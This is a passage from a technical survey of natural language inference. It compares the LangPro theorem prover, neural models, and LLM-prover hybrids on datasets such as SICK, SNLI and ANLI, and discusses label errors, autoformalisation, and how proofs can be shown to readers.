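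SLITE has the same accuracy as LangPro with three parsers, which makes the comparison even clearer. Calculated from its scores for each label, its precision on entailments and contradictions is about 80% and its recall is about 79%. SLITE finds many more entailments and contradictions than LangPro, but about one in five of those it reports is wrong.

A neural model could also be more cautious, answering "entailment" or "contradiction" only when its score for that label is very high. MonaLog's developers tried this with a version of BERT they had trained on extra data. When they relabelled as neutral every entailment or contradiction verdict with a score below 0.95, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 86.7%. With a strict enough threshold, a neural model might match LangPro's precision at the same coverage. The scores above don't rule this out, because they include every verdict the neural models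 give. High precision alone is therefore not a strong argument for proofs.

Coverage is probably lower on ordinary text than on SICK, whose sentences are short and simple. *Combining Axiom Injection and Knowledge Base Completion for Efficient Natural Language Inference* (2018) describes SICK as a good test of negation and quantifiers but not of complex relations between words. In 2023, Abzianidze thought it realistic to obtain proofs for at least 20,000 of the more than one million human-labelled NLI problems, which is a cautious minimum but only about 2% of the total. Abzianidze also says the approach does not yet cover counting and comparatives, among other things.

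### Why provers miss so much

One missing fact can leave a branch open and block an otherwise complete proof. Suppose a proof needs three facts about word meanings, and each has an 80% chance of being in the prover's knowledge base. If the chances are independent, the prover will find the proof only 51% of the time (0.8³). With five facts, the figure falls to 33%. A neural model doesn't depend on having every fact in this way. If it has learned only a weak connection between two words, its score for entailment may be a little lower but still higher than its scores for contradiction and neutral.

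The missing facts are often obvious to a person. The natural-deduction system could not prove that "Some people are walking" follows from "A group of explorers is walking through the grass" because it had no axiom that explorers are people. *NeuralLog* (2021) describes a system that combines logical and neural reasoning. In an example about a man doing a bicycle trick in midair, that system missed the entailment because it lacked the fact that a man doing a bicycle trick is a cyclist.

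Different provers often fail on the same problems. Kalouli and colleagues ran five symbolic systems on all of SICK: LangPro, MonaLog, two versions of the natural-deduction system, and GKR4NLI, which compares graphs of the sentences' meanings. All five answered "neutral" on 1,070 pairs that SICK labels as entailments or contradictions, about a quarter of all such pairs. Some of those labels may be wrong, but adding another prover of the same kind would probably not help much with the rest.

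False proofs are rarer because the prover returns "neutral" unless it finds specific evidence. To prove an entailment that doesn't hold, it has to close the branch that describes the real counterexample, which it can do only if a bad parse, a false fact or an unsound rule affects that branch. When three or more of the five systems agreed on an entailment or a contradiction, their answer matched SICK's label in 2,537 of 2,579 cases (98.4%).

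Adding knowledge raises recall but makes more such errors possible. With axioms about single words, the natural-deduction system's recall rose from 46.5% to 63.6%, and precision fell by less than two points. Adding axioms about phrases raised recall to 77.3% but cut precision to 84.2%. One bad axiom was that every man is a biker. The system had learned it from a pair in which "a man on a yellow sport bike" becomes "a biker on a yellow sport bike", but had dropped the condition that the man is on a bike. It then used the axiom to prove that "A man is jumping into an empty pool" contradicts "There is no biker jumping in the air".

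### What accuracy hides in neural models

Neural models can get a label right for reasons unrelated to whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (Boufouss, Pommeret et al., 2026) cites a 2018 experiment in which a simple classifier read only the hypothesis. It was right on 67% of the problems in the Stanford corpus (SNLI) and 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar corpus with more varied text, compared with about a third for guessing.

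Crowd workers wrote the SNLI hypotheses to fit a given label and fell into habits, such as using a negative word for a contradiction. SICK's workers only labelled existing sentences, and a hypothesis-only model scores 56.9% on that dataset, barely better than always answering "neutral". But SICK has other shortcuts, such as negative words that hint at the label.

A prover can't exploit cues found in the hypothesis alone, because a hypothesis will not close a tableau by itself unless it contradicts itself or is true whatever the facts are. This is an advantage of proofs even when the prover has low coverage.

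NLI systems can also fail on simple word substitutions. Abzianidze cites a 2018 study by Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg in which NLI systems failed on new sentences that required only simple inferences about words. For instance, a system should not infer that a man is holding a guitar because he is holding a saxophone. A model can lack this kind of knowledge and still do well on a test set if the test sentences resemble the training sentences closely enough.

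Models from 2026 still show a version of this problem. Boufouss and colleagues trained a small language model on facts extracted from SNLI until it scored 89.2% there, then tested it without further training on ANLI, a harder set whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models. The model got between 28.5% and 33.0% right on the three parts of ANLI, no better than guessing. Some drop was inevitable on a set designed this way, but a model that had learned from SNLI how to judge whether one sentence follows from another should have done better than chance.

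Larger models can have weaknesses that their overall scores don't show. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tests models on Japanese particles such as *mo*, which roughly means "also". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on 85.1% of the problems without being shown any examples, but on only 41.5% of the 1,057 problems that depend on a presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted. "Ken also came", for example, presupposes that someone else came. OpenAI has since released stronger models that may do better.

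The largest models might get the same SNLI problems right by actual inference or by relying on the old hypothesis-only cues, and accuracy cannot distinguish the two. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* (2026) still treats the question as open and proposes comparing language models alone with versions that can use retrieved information or proofs. The test problems would include changes that preserve an inference and changes that reverse it. For instance, if the premise is "A pug is barking" and the hypothesis is "A dog is barking", replacing "pug" with "poodle" should leave the verdict unchanged, while adding "not" to the hypothesis should change the verdict to contradiction. A model that only recognises familiar wording may fail one of these tests.

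### When the gold label is wrong

LangPro's precision is measured against SICK's labels, which are unreliable. Abzianidze noted in 2015 that the prover's verdicts were accurate enough to pick out dubious problems in the dataset. Abzianidze later suggested that experts should check the proofs that contradict SICK's labels, and expected the experts to find the prover right in many cases.

Many of the dubious labels depend on whether the two sentences are about the same person. SICK labels "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" as neutral, but "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction. Either label would be reasonable for either pair. *MonaLog* counts at least 19 test pairs labeled neutral in which one sentence has "man" where the other has "woman", and at least 17 similar pairs labeled contradiction, so no consistent policy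 could match both sets of labels.

Experts don't always agree on the corrections either. When MonaLog's developers reviewed the 409 labels that Kalouli and colleagues had changed, the two teams assigned the same label in only 246 cases, or 60%. These were the difficult cases, so agreement on the whole set would be higher. *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) describes a Japanese version of SICK labeled by crowd workers who had passed a ten-question test. All three annotators chose the same label for 70.1% of the pairs.

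Correcting some of the test set's labels raised the precision of MonaLog's contradiction verdicts from 80% to 95% and its overall accuracy from 77.2% to 81.7%. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.0%, and adding MonaLog to BERT now raised accuracy by about one point. However, MonaLog's developers had tuned it to the corrected labels, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

This kind of correction could raise LangPro's accuracy much less. With three parsers, only about 30 of its proofs on the test set disagree with the gold label. If all of those proofs were correct, its accuracy would rise by less than one point. With learned relations, the maximum gain would be just under two points.

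Wrong labels can also make a prover look better than it is. Kalouli and colleagues later re-annotated the whole of SICK, giving each pair one label based on strict logic and, where necessary, another based on common sense. About 9% of the labels changed. Under the strict standard, the most common change was from neutral to contradiction, which affected 699 pairs. A prover that finds no proof for one of these pairs is now marked wrong for answering "neutral", which the original labels counted as correct. Torres-Moreno and colleagues give LangPro's accuracy on the new labels as 75.5% for strict logic and 74.0% for common sense, compared with 82.1% on the original labels in 2017.

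One reason a logic-based prover does worse on labels based on logic is that the annotators assumed, where possible, that both sentences described the same people and events. They would label "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking" a contradiction, but under the prover's literal reading, the sentences could describe two different people. The annotators' "strict logic" therefore includes an assumption that the sentences do not state. A prover could add this assumption as a setting, as LangPro's strong alignment partly does, but the proof would then depend on it.

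Neural models lose accuracy on the new labels too. RoBERTa fell from 90.5% to 83.9% on the strict labels, but recovered to 87.9% when Kalouli and colleagues trained it on strict labels as well. BERT adapted less well. On the pairs whose strict label differs from the original, it scored 20.1% after training on the original labels and only 29.4% after training on the new ones. The same change in training labels raised SLITE's score from 24.8% to 50.8%. These pairs make up about a ninth of the test set, so a model can fail on most of them and still score fairly well overall.

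In their re-annotation, Kalouli and colleagues accepted 4,274 pairs without checking them by hand because SICK and all five symbolic systems labeled them "neutral". If the crowd annotators and all five systems missed the same entailment, the new label is still wrong.

### Classifying from graphs alone

Boufouss and colleagues tried to measure what a neural model loses when its input must be readable by a person. One program splits each sentence into simple statements, and another turns the statements into triples, each consisting of two terms and one of 28 permitted relations. The system then adds background facts from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, chooses a label from the resulting lists without seeing the original sentences.

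In one of their examples, the premise is that two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. The lists include:

```
knowledge:   girl IsA child; park AtLocation outdoors
premise:     girl CapableOf play; play AtLocation park
hypothesis:  child AtLocation outdoors
```

A reader can check whether each triple matches the sentences and whether each background fact is true. If a triple is wrong, the reader can correct it and run the classifier again.

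For comparison, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same language model on the original sentences:

| Test set | Graphs only | Text | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 89.7 | 91.6 | 1.9 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 56.5 | 70.4 | 13.9 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.2 | 57.2 | 11.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 46.3 | 55.3 | 9.0 |

They call the difference the "price of interpretability". On SNLI, it is close to the variation between training runs. Three runs of the graph model gave 89.2%, 89.4% and 90.4%, while the text model had only one run. The differences on ANLI are too large to explain this way. Given both the graphs and the text, the model reached 92.1% accuracy on SNLI, slightly higher than with the text alone.

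### Does interpretability itself cost accuracy?

Boufouss and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the representation. In problems where the two models disagreed, they found that the triples had often lost the detail that decided the answer, such as the difference between "since 1953" and "in 1953". The 28 relations also cannot accurately express "taller than", "at least three" or "X believes that Y". Such details rarely matter in SNLI's captions but often do in ANLI's longer passages. A shortage of training data does not explain the loss, since about 600,000 additional pairs raised accuracy on ANLI by an average of only 0.6 points.

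If this is right, interpretability itself is not the problem, because separate relations for "since" and "in" would make the list more accurate and no harder to read. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the choice of relations and how much from mistakes in producing the triples. The program that splits the sentences got stuck in repetitive loops on 7% of the ANLI sentences, and the procedure for cleaning up its output can delete facts. Boufouss and colleagues suggest a study in which people repair wrong predictions by editing the triples, which could help separate the two causes. If people can write a correct set of triples and the classifier then gets the label right, the extraction was at fault.

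The triples also explain less of the decision than a proof would. A reader can inspect them as the classifier's input, but a neural network still chooses the label. If the label is wrong even though every triple is correct, the reader has no intermediate step to dispute. The network could also still use cues from the hypothesis, since the hypothesis triples keep negation as a separate kind of relation.

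One of the study's results suggests that the list of triples can leave out part of the reason for a verdict. In the soccer example, the conclusion seems to depend on the background facts that girls are children and that parks are outdoors. Yet removing all the background facts barely changed accuracy on SNLI, which was 89.5% without them and 89.2% in the otherwise identical run with them. Boufouss and colleagues conclude that SNLI is simple enough not to need the extra facts. But something has to connect "girl" with "child", and if the listed facts don't, the connection is probably in the network's weights.

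SLITE is interpretable in yet another way. It combines its 17 measurements in a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each one contributed. When Torres-Moreno and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from SICK, leaving only entailment and contradiction, SLITE scored 96% and RoBERTa 98%. With all three labels, SLITE scored more than seven points below RoBERTa's 90.5%, so much of the difficulty seems to lie in recognising neutral pairs. But the model's parts are hard to judge separately. For example, it multiplies one of its similarity scores by 0.6 if the hypothesis uses a more specific word than the premise. That number was chosen by a search over possible settings, and a reader can't call it true or false, just as they can't with a network's weights.

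LangPro instead loses accuracy when it lacks a rule or fact about a word. Its logical forms keep almost all the words of the sentence, so "since 1953" and "in 1953" remain distinct. But unless someone has supplied a rule or fact about "since", LangPro can't use the difference and answers "neutral". More rules and better facts about words could reduce this loss without making the proofs harder to inspect, although added knowledge can easily introduce errors, as the phrase axioms did.

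Some difference in scores may still be unavoidable. A neural model can use anything that helps predict the label, including patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses, while a prover can use only its rules and facts. When a label is debatable, those patterns may help the model guess which label most annotators chose. Even a prover with perfect logic and complete word knowledge would still get some of those labels wrong.

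## Provers combined with large language models

LangPro answers "neutral" whenever a proof needs a rule or a fact about word meaning that it lacks. A large language model can handle almost any English sentence and produce common knowledge on request, but its stated reasons may not be what determined its answer. Since 2024, several systems have combined language models with theorem provers. The language model translates the sentences into logical formulas and supplies missing background facts, and the prover checks whether the conclusion follows. If the proof fails, the language model receives a description of the failure and revises its output.

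Researchers call the translation step autoformalisation. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that it involves choosing a vocabulary as well as a logical structure. They give three possible formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

```
∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))
∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))
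∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))
```

All three are defensible. The second can't represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent grades. The names don't affect the prover's result, which would be the same if `Student` were called `P1`. The prover also can't connect `Passed` with `PassedSomeExam` unless another formula relates them. Without such a formula, it will fail to prove a valid inference if the translator uses one of these predicates for the premise and the other for the hypothesis.

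### From a failed proof to an added fact

*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Faithful-Refiner and prints several of its attempts in full. In one, the hypothesis is "Some viruses have a coating of phospholipids". The dataset's two-sentence explanation is that some viruses have an envelope of phospholipids and proteins, and that proteins are sometimes coats of a virus.

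The language model first identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence, then writes the formulas. The hypothesis becomes:

```
∃x y z e. Virus(x) ∧ Coating(y) ∧ Phospholipids(z)
          ∧ Have(e) ∧ Agent(e, x) ∧ Patient(e, y) ∧ Of(y, z)
```

This formula treats having as an event, e, in which the virus x has a coating y of phospholipids. The formula for the first explanatory sentence is almost the same, but it has `Envelope(y)` in place of `Coating(y)` and also includes the proteins.

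The system passes the formulas to Isabelle, a program for checking formal proofs, which runs several automatic provers. They find no proof, because nothing connects envelopes with coatings. The language model then writes a proof sketch, and the provers try each step separately. They fail at the step from "y is an envelope" to "y is a coating".

The failed step goes back to the language model, which adds two sentences to the explanation. One of them, "An envelope can be considered a type of coating", becomes ∀x (Envelope(x) → Coating(x)). The proof now succeeds, using only this fact and the first original sentence.

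A reader can judge the added fact without knowing any logic. A virologist might object to it, since a virus's "coat" usually means the protein shell inside the envelope. The language model also translated every sentence again for the second attempt, changing `Of(y, z)` in the hypothesis to `Component(y, z)`. This is harmless here because a coating of phospholipids does have phospholipids as a component, and the model made the same change in the explanation. But a new translation could make the proof succeed by making the hypothesis easier to prove, so a reader has to compare the goal with the original sentence after every round.

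### What the reported percentages measure

Quan and colleagues tested Faithful-Refiner on 100 problems each from e-SNLI and two datasets of science questions, QASC and WorldTree. They used four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3) and compared the results with those of Explanation-Refiner, their 2024 system. They report that autoformalisation improved by 18.46% on e-SNLI, 34.2% on QASC and 39.77% on WorldTree.

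These percentages are relative increases in a similarity score, not differences in the share of correct translations. A separate program turned each formula back into a sentence, and the researchers measured how similar the result was to the original sentence on a scale where identical sentences score 1. The average score rose from 0.67 to 0.79 on e-SNLI, from 0.57 to 0.78 on QASC and from 0.42 to 0.60 on WorldTree.

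The score is a weak test of meaning. For the sentence "The boy is inside of the building", a good formula scored 0.93. A formula that left out the building scored 0.81, which is higher than Faithful-Refiner's average on any of the three datasets.

A second set of results counts the explanations from which the prover could derive the hypothesis, before and after up to ten rounds of repair. With DeepSeek-V3, the best of the four models, they were:

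| Dataset | Provable at first | Provable after repair | Explanation-Refiner after repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| e-SNLI | 41% | 95% | 69% |
| QASC | 17% | 90% | 38% |
| WorldTree | 7% | 73% | 31% |

Averaged over the four models, the gains over the older system were 29.5, 51.5 and 41.25 percentage points. They show that the repair loop got much better at producing explanations that work in the prover, but they don't measure whether the added facts are true or the formulas match their sentences.

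A prover can succeed often even when many of the formulas are wrong. Faithful-Refiner asks the language model to check its own use of "every" and "some". When the researchers removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on QASC rose slightly, from 90% to 93%, but people who examined a sample of the formulas found quantifier errors in 35% of them. The prover could not detect these errors because a formula with the wrong quantifier is still well-formed.

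The check is itself flawed because it has the language model compare the quantifiers with real-world knowledge rather than with the sentence. If an explanation falsely stated that all animals are mammals, the check could replace "all" with "some" and hide the mistake.

A false formula can also sit beside a true sentence. In a WorldTree example, the hypothesis is that a forest fire would cause deer to die or leave a woodland. The proof succeeds after the model adds that a forest fire is a kind of wildfire. Among the sentences it uses is "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment", which is true. The formula for it is:

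```
∀x y z. NaturalDisaster(x) ∧ Animal(y) ∧ Environment(z)
        → ∃e. Leave(e) ∧ Agent(e, y) ∧ Patient(e, z)
```

Taken literally, the formula means that if there is a natural disaster anywhere, every animal leaves every environment. It drops the word "can" and any connection between the disaster and the place. Someone who reads only the English would accept this step, but the proof depends on the formula.

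### Checking a tree node by node

A single mistake in a long explanation can block the whole proof, and it may be hard to tell which sentence caused the failure. *Decompose-and-Formalise* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by breaking the argument into an entailment tree. In its system, LLM-TP Tree, a language model generates intermediate conclusions, the prover checks each one from the bottom up, and the system repairs only the part that fails.

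In one illustration, the premises are that Rosa is the daughter of José, a building contractor, and that building contractors are responsible for the day-to-day oversight of a construction site. The hypothesis is that Rosa is the daughter of someone responsible for the oversight of traffic. The language model proposes the intermediate conclusion that Rosa's parent is responsible for the oversight of a construction site. The prover can't derive this, so the system adds the premise that José is a person. The prover then can't get from construction sites to traffic, so the system adds the premise that anyone responsible for overseeing a construction site is also responsible for overseeing traffic. With this addition, the entailment is marked as valid.

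The tree makes it easy to see that the added premise is false. A reader can accept everything up to the construction site and reject the last step. But the repaired explanation counts as a success in the system's success rate.

The researchers tested LLM-TP Tree with five language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-Max, on 122 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, and 150 from each of three other datasets. These are the average shares of explanations that the prover accepted after repair:

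| System | FOLIO | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | EntailmentBank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Explanation-Refiner (2024) | 61% | 73% | 76% | 24% |
| Faithful-Refiner (2025) | 76% | 86% | 87% | 47% |
| LLM-TP Tree (2026) | 88% | 95% | 97% | 73% |

The paper's headline gains of 26.2, 21.7, 21.6 and 48.9 points are over the 2024 system. The gains over Faithful-Refiner are about half as large. On EntailmentBank, which has the most natural sentences of the four datasets, the repair loop raised the share of provable explanations from 21% to 70% with GPT-4o.

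LLM-TP Tree's proofs also include more intermediate conclusions than Explanation-Refiner's, which gives a reader more steps to challenge. On ProofWriter problems whose reference proofs were five steps deep, GPT-4o's successful proofs had an average depth of 4.7 with LLM-TP Tree and 3.2 with Explanation-Refiner.

To make translation easier, the system first splits each sentence into short statements. A neural NLI model then checks that each statement follows from the sentence. Its verdicts help determine the prover's input but come with no derivation to inspect. The model also doesn't check the reverse direction, whether the statements together imply the sentence. The language model's instructions include an example that splits "Professional actors are in a summer performance" into three statements: the people are professional, the people are actors, and the performance is during summer. Each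 follows from the sentence, but together they don't imply that the actors are in the performance. If this sentence were the hypothesis, the prover could derive all three statements without establishing that the actors perform.

The translation method fills in a template in stages, first with the things mentioned, then the events, then who did what. In 200 sampled EntailmentBank formalisations, this cut quantifier errors to 3%, from 23% with Faithful-Refiner. But the paper's worked example contains a quantifier error, because its formula for the forest fire sentence applies "for all" to the events of dying and leaving. The formula therefore implies that if there is a forest fire, a deer and a woodland, either every event is the deer's death or every event is the deer leaving the woodland.

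### Proofs that decide and proofs that support

Both repair systems start by assuming that the hypothesis follows, then look for facts that make it provable. Finding a proof is weak evidence that it does follow, since a system that can add any premise can prove any hypothesis. In the extreme case, it could add "if the premises are true, so is the hypothesis". The useful information is in the facts the proof needed, as in the example of Rosa and the traffic.

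The facts that LangPro learns from known labels have to improve accuracy across a whole training set, while those that Faithful-Refiner adds only have to work for the problem they were added for.

Quan and colleagues also separately tested using the prover's result to choose the label. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o got 55.1% of the problems right with an ordinary chain of thought and 98.7% as the translator in LLM-TP Tree. GPT-5 nano got 100% with a chain of thought and 98.7% with the prover. On PrOntoQA, prompting the model directly was usually at least as accurate as using the prover. When a model can solve the problems by itself, the prover can improve accuracy only a little, and a bad translation can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The prover still provides a derivation on which the label depends.

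In *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Feng and Bikakis (2026) also let a solver determine the verdict. A parser and a fixed set of rules turn each sentence into short propositions joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". A small neural network then decides whether a premise proposition entails or contradicts each hypothesis proposition that has no exact match. For example, if the premise contains "dog runs" and "cat sleeps" and the hypothesis contains "dog moves", the network should decide that "dog runs" entails "dog moves". Feng and Bikakis cite two other systems, both from 2025, that combine language models with provers, one by Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds and one for French by a group that includes Abzianidze.

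The solver treats each link as an extra fact and runs the same two tests as LangPro's tableaux, one for entailment and one for contradiction.

Nobody labelled the correct links. Training rewards the network for links that lead the solver to the gold label, and this raised accuracy by 11 to 27 percentage points over a network trained on whole sentences and applied to the propositions without further training. But a network of the same type that read the whole sentences and chose the label directly was more accurate on every test:

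| Test set | Links and solver | Network alone |
|---|---:|---:|
| SNLI | 78.2% | 85.2% |
| MNLI, matched | 61.4% | 79.1% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| SICK | 84.2% | 87.1% |

The result on SICK is almost the same as LangPro's 84.4% with learned relations.

The links are less reliable than the labels suggest. On pairs of propositions from SNLI and MNLI, the network recognised at least 96% of the entailments but only 29% to 45% of the neutral pairs, so it tends to link unrelated propositions. In a sample of 2,000 wrong verdicts, 63% involved at least one unacceptable link, 66% involved a misrepresented sentence, and many involved both. Feng and Bikakis add that even a correct label doesn't guarantee correct links.

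Each link is an input to the solver, so a reader who spots a bad one can remove it and run the solver again, but can't find out why the network proposed it. The reader also can't review the links in advance, as they could with LangPro's list of 312 learned relations, because the network produces links separately for each pair of sentences.

### Checking the translation by machine

*FOL-Proof* checks a language model's formula for a sentence against a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar produces the sentence's possible readings, and fixed rules turn each reading into a formula. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is logically equivalent to any of these formulas. "Every student saw a teacher", for instance, has one reading in which the students may have seen different teachers and another in which they all saw the same one, and a formula for either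 would be acceptable.

If one reading matches, the system certifies the translation. It rejects the translation only after searching all the readings it can handle without finding a match, and otherwise it abstains.

The translations needed such a check because many were wrong. Three small language models, with about four to seven billion parameters, correctly translated between 66% and 74% of the sentences in three standard datasets, but only 23% in a new set of longer sentences. Larger models would presumably do better.

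Using a language model to judge the translations was not a good substitute. On the longer sentences, the best of the three judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only half of the incorrect ones, which each contained a single deliberate error. *FOL-Proof* classified all 2,000 formulas correctly.

The researchers then used the translations to answer reasoning questions, with and without the check:

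| | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | PrOntoQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No check: correct, of all questions | 76.5% | 85.3% | 51.1% |
| No check: correct, of those answered | 85.2% | 88.4% | 98.6% |
| With check: correct, of all questions | 25.5% | 70.2% | 56.7% |
| With check: correct, of those answered | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the check, every answer was correct, but the system answered only about a quarter of the ProofWriter questions because a single uncertified premise blocked an answer. LangPro also gives up coverage for precision, but on much more varied sentences. These three datasets contain mostly artificial sentences, and the researchers had to write separate conventions for each, with help from a language model.

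The certificate is also only as reliable as the grammar. Given a sentence of the form "Some student is not tall", the system accepted a formula meaning that no student is tall, because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. Hardly any speaker would intend that reading. LangPro made a similar error with the man who had no hat, where the words were right but a negation covered too much of the sentence.

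*FOL-Proof* can send rejected translations back to the language model for repair. In an experiment with 500 of them, the success rate depended on the feedback. Within three attempts, the system certified 4.8% of the translations when it only told the model to try again, 22.8% when it gave a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when it showed the acceptable formulas, though the model could then pass by copying one of them.

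### What changes for a reader used to LangPro

Premise 1 of the argument for proofs was that the verdict depends on whether the proof succeeds. This is true of LangPro and of Feng and Bikakis's system, and it is true of LLM-TP Tree when the prover determines the label. It is false when a repair loop starts from the verdict.

Premise 2, that every step follows by a named rule, still holds for the machine, since Isabelle rejects invalid steps. But the final virus proof is one line naming the two facts it used and the automatic procedure that combined them. A reader can see which facts the conclusion depends on but not how the procedure derived the conclusion from them, whereas a LangPro tableau shows each split and closure.

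The added facts are in one way easier to judge than LangPro's, because they are ordinary sentences. "An envelope can be considered a type of coating" is clearer than a symbol between two dictionary words, and it avoids some of the doubt about which sense WordNet matched. But in the forest fire proof, the reader must also judge the formula in premise 3, and `Patient(e, z)` means little to most people.

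The largest difference concerns premise 4, that the formulas mean what the sentences mean. LangPro's logical forms keep the sentence's words, and written rules rearrange them after parsing. Its learned parser can group "no" with the wrong phrase, but it doesn't replace "of" with "component" or drop "can". A language model can make either change without producing a reason that a reader could check.

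A language model's mistakes are also harder to correct permanently. When a LangPro rule mishandles a construction, a maintainer can fix every later sentence of that kind by changing the rule. When a language model mistranslates "can", there is no rule to change. A developer can alter the instructions or add a check, but has to test whether that worked.

This work does not test premise 5, that readers catch errors. Quan and colleagues had people look for mistakes in the formulas to measure the systems' error rates, but did not compare readers who had a proof with readers who had none.

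### Language models as proof writers

A language model could also write the whole proof, and a simple program could check each step. In their May 2026 benchmark, ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models on writing proofs in a small formal language, finding errors in existing proofs and filling in missing steps. The problems use abstract symbols, so a model can't rely on facts such as dogs being animals.

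On one of the basic proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 35% of the problems, DeepSeek 3.1 solved 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 94%. On a harder task, o3 solved 22% and o4-mini 6%. These models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe progress over the period as strikingly rapid, though the hardest tasks in their benchmark were still unsolved at publication.

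The checker ignores small slips in notation and reports the first real error in the reasoning. It showed that the best models' proofs often followed a sound plan but contained mistakes in carrying it out. The reported error would give a reader a specific line to inspect, as a disputed line does in a tableau.

Models also wrote steps that they rejected when shown the same inference alone, and even top models did this often. Having the same model recheck its steps could therefore catch some errors, but a step's presence in a proof is poor evidence that the model would accept that step on its own. A mechanical checker avoids this inconsistency because it applies the same rules every time.

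The checker can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the model used the proof to choose its answer. ProofGrid also supplies its problems as formulas, so it doesn't test whether a model can translate English into logic. A model with a perfect score could still mistranslate "Natural disasters can cause animals to leave an environment" as a claim about every animal and every environment, then build valid proofs on that claim.

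## How much of a proof to show a reader

A reader can catch a mistranslated sentence or a false fact only if they reach the line that contains it, which is harder in a long proof. To show that a person holds an animal if a boy cradles a hedgehog, Abzianidze prints a proof with about a dozen entries on three branches. LangPro's actual tree for the same inference has 53 entries on eight branches.

Many of the extra entries come from steps the proof doesn't need, which the prover can't identify in advance. Marking the hypothesis false means that no person holds an animal, and the prover can apply this to any individual on the branch. Applying it to the boy leads to the proof. Applying it to the hedgehog produces one branch where the hedgehog is not a person and another where it holds no animal. Neither helps, and if the prover takes this step early, it has to repeat the same later steps to close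 both branches.

Once the tableau has closed, a program can remove the steps that the proof didn't need. It starts from the pairs of entries that clash, traces them back to the sentences, and deletes every entry it didn't pass through. If one side of a split closes without using the entry that the split added there, the split was unnecessary, and the program can delete it along with the other side. The resulting proof is much shorter, but it is no longer a record of the search.

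### Four levels of detail

Abzianidze proposes four kinds of explanation that a program could extract from LangPro's proofs. Abzianidze intends them for testing other NLI systems, but they are also four options for what to show a person. For the proof that "Many birds hover high" contradicts "Few birds fly", they would look roughly like this:

| Explanation | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Word facts | Hovering is flying; "many" and "few" exclude each other |
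| Word facts and rules | The same two facts, plus the rules for monotonicity, for dropping "high" and for closing branches |
| Tree in words | The branching tree, with phrases such as "many birds fly" in place of formulas and no rule names |
| Full proof | The tree, with the facts and rules attached to the steps that use them |

If someone had wrongly listed "no" as upward monotone in LangPro's table of word properties, the prover could infer "No birds fly" from the premise "No birds hover high". It would then report that the premise contradicts "Many birds fly". The right answer is neutral, because birds can fly without hovering.

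This faulty proof uses the word facts that hovering is flying and that "no" and "many" exclude each other. Both are as acceptable as the facts in the correct proof, so a reader shown only these facts would find nothing wrong. Readers can spot a false fact in such a list, such as "every cat is a dog" from the Dutch prover, but they can't see whether a true one was misused. The list can also be empty, as it is for the proof that "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly", which needs no stored facts about birds or flying.

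If the rules were added, the reader would see that the proof used upward monotonicity. That wouldn't help much either, since the correct proof about "many" uses the same rule. The reader would have to know which word the prover applied it to.

The tree in words makes the mistake much easier to find:

```
no birds hover high : true
many birds fly : true
├── c hovers high : true
│   c flies : false
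│   c hovers : true           closed
└── no birds fly : true       closed
```

In the split, either something hovers without flying or no birds fly. A reader who has never heard of monotonicity can see that this leaves out the ordinary case, in which some birds fly without hovering. Similarly, most people wouldn't notice a problem with LangPro's rule about phrases like "do a dance" from its name, but they probably would if they saw a branch close because someone got a call and didn't call.

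The full proof adds little to this for a reader who only wants to know whether the verdict is right. It is more useful to a maintainer, who can go from the named rule to the table where "no" has the wrong property. Even the full proof would omit some steps under Abzianidze's proposal. None of the four explanations shows which sense of a word WordNet matched.

### Making a proof shorter

The steps that Abzianidze would omit are those with no effect on meaning. In a tableau from Abzianidze's 2020 slides for "Not all birds fly" and "Some bird does not fly", 4 of the 12 entries only move words between the logical form and the argument list. Two of them isolate "not" so that a rule can remove it, and the other two put the rest of the sentence back together. Without these four, and with the others in words, the proof is:

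```
not all birds fly : true
some bird does not fly : false
all birds fly : false
c is a bird : true
c flies : false
├── c is a bird : false       closed
└── c does not fly : false
    c flies : true            closed
```

Omitting these steps is safe because their effects remain visible. If a faulty step swapped the arguments of "love", for instance, "John loves Mary" would lead to "Mary loves John", and the reader would notice the error even without seeing the step.

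LangPro's shortcut rules can make the proof even shorter. The second line means there is no bird that doesn't fly. Since c is a bird, one shortcut lets the prover conclude directly that "c does not fly" is false. This removes the split and leaves seven entries in a single column. Another shortcut starts from "some bird hovers", marked true, and "some bird flies", marked false, and introduces a bird that hovers and does not fly in one step.

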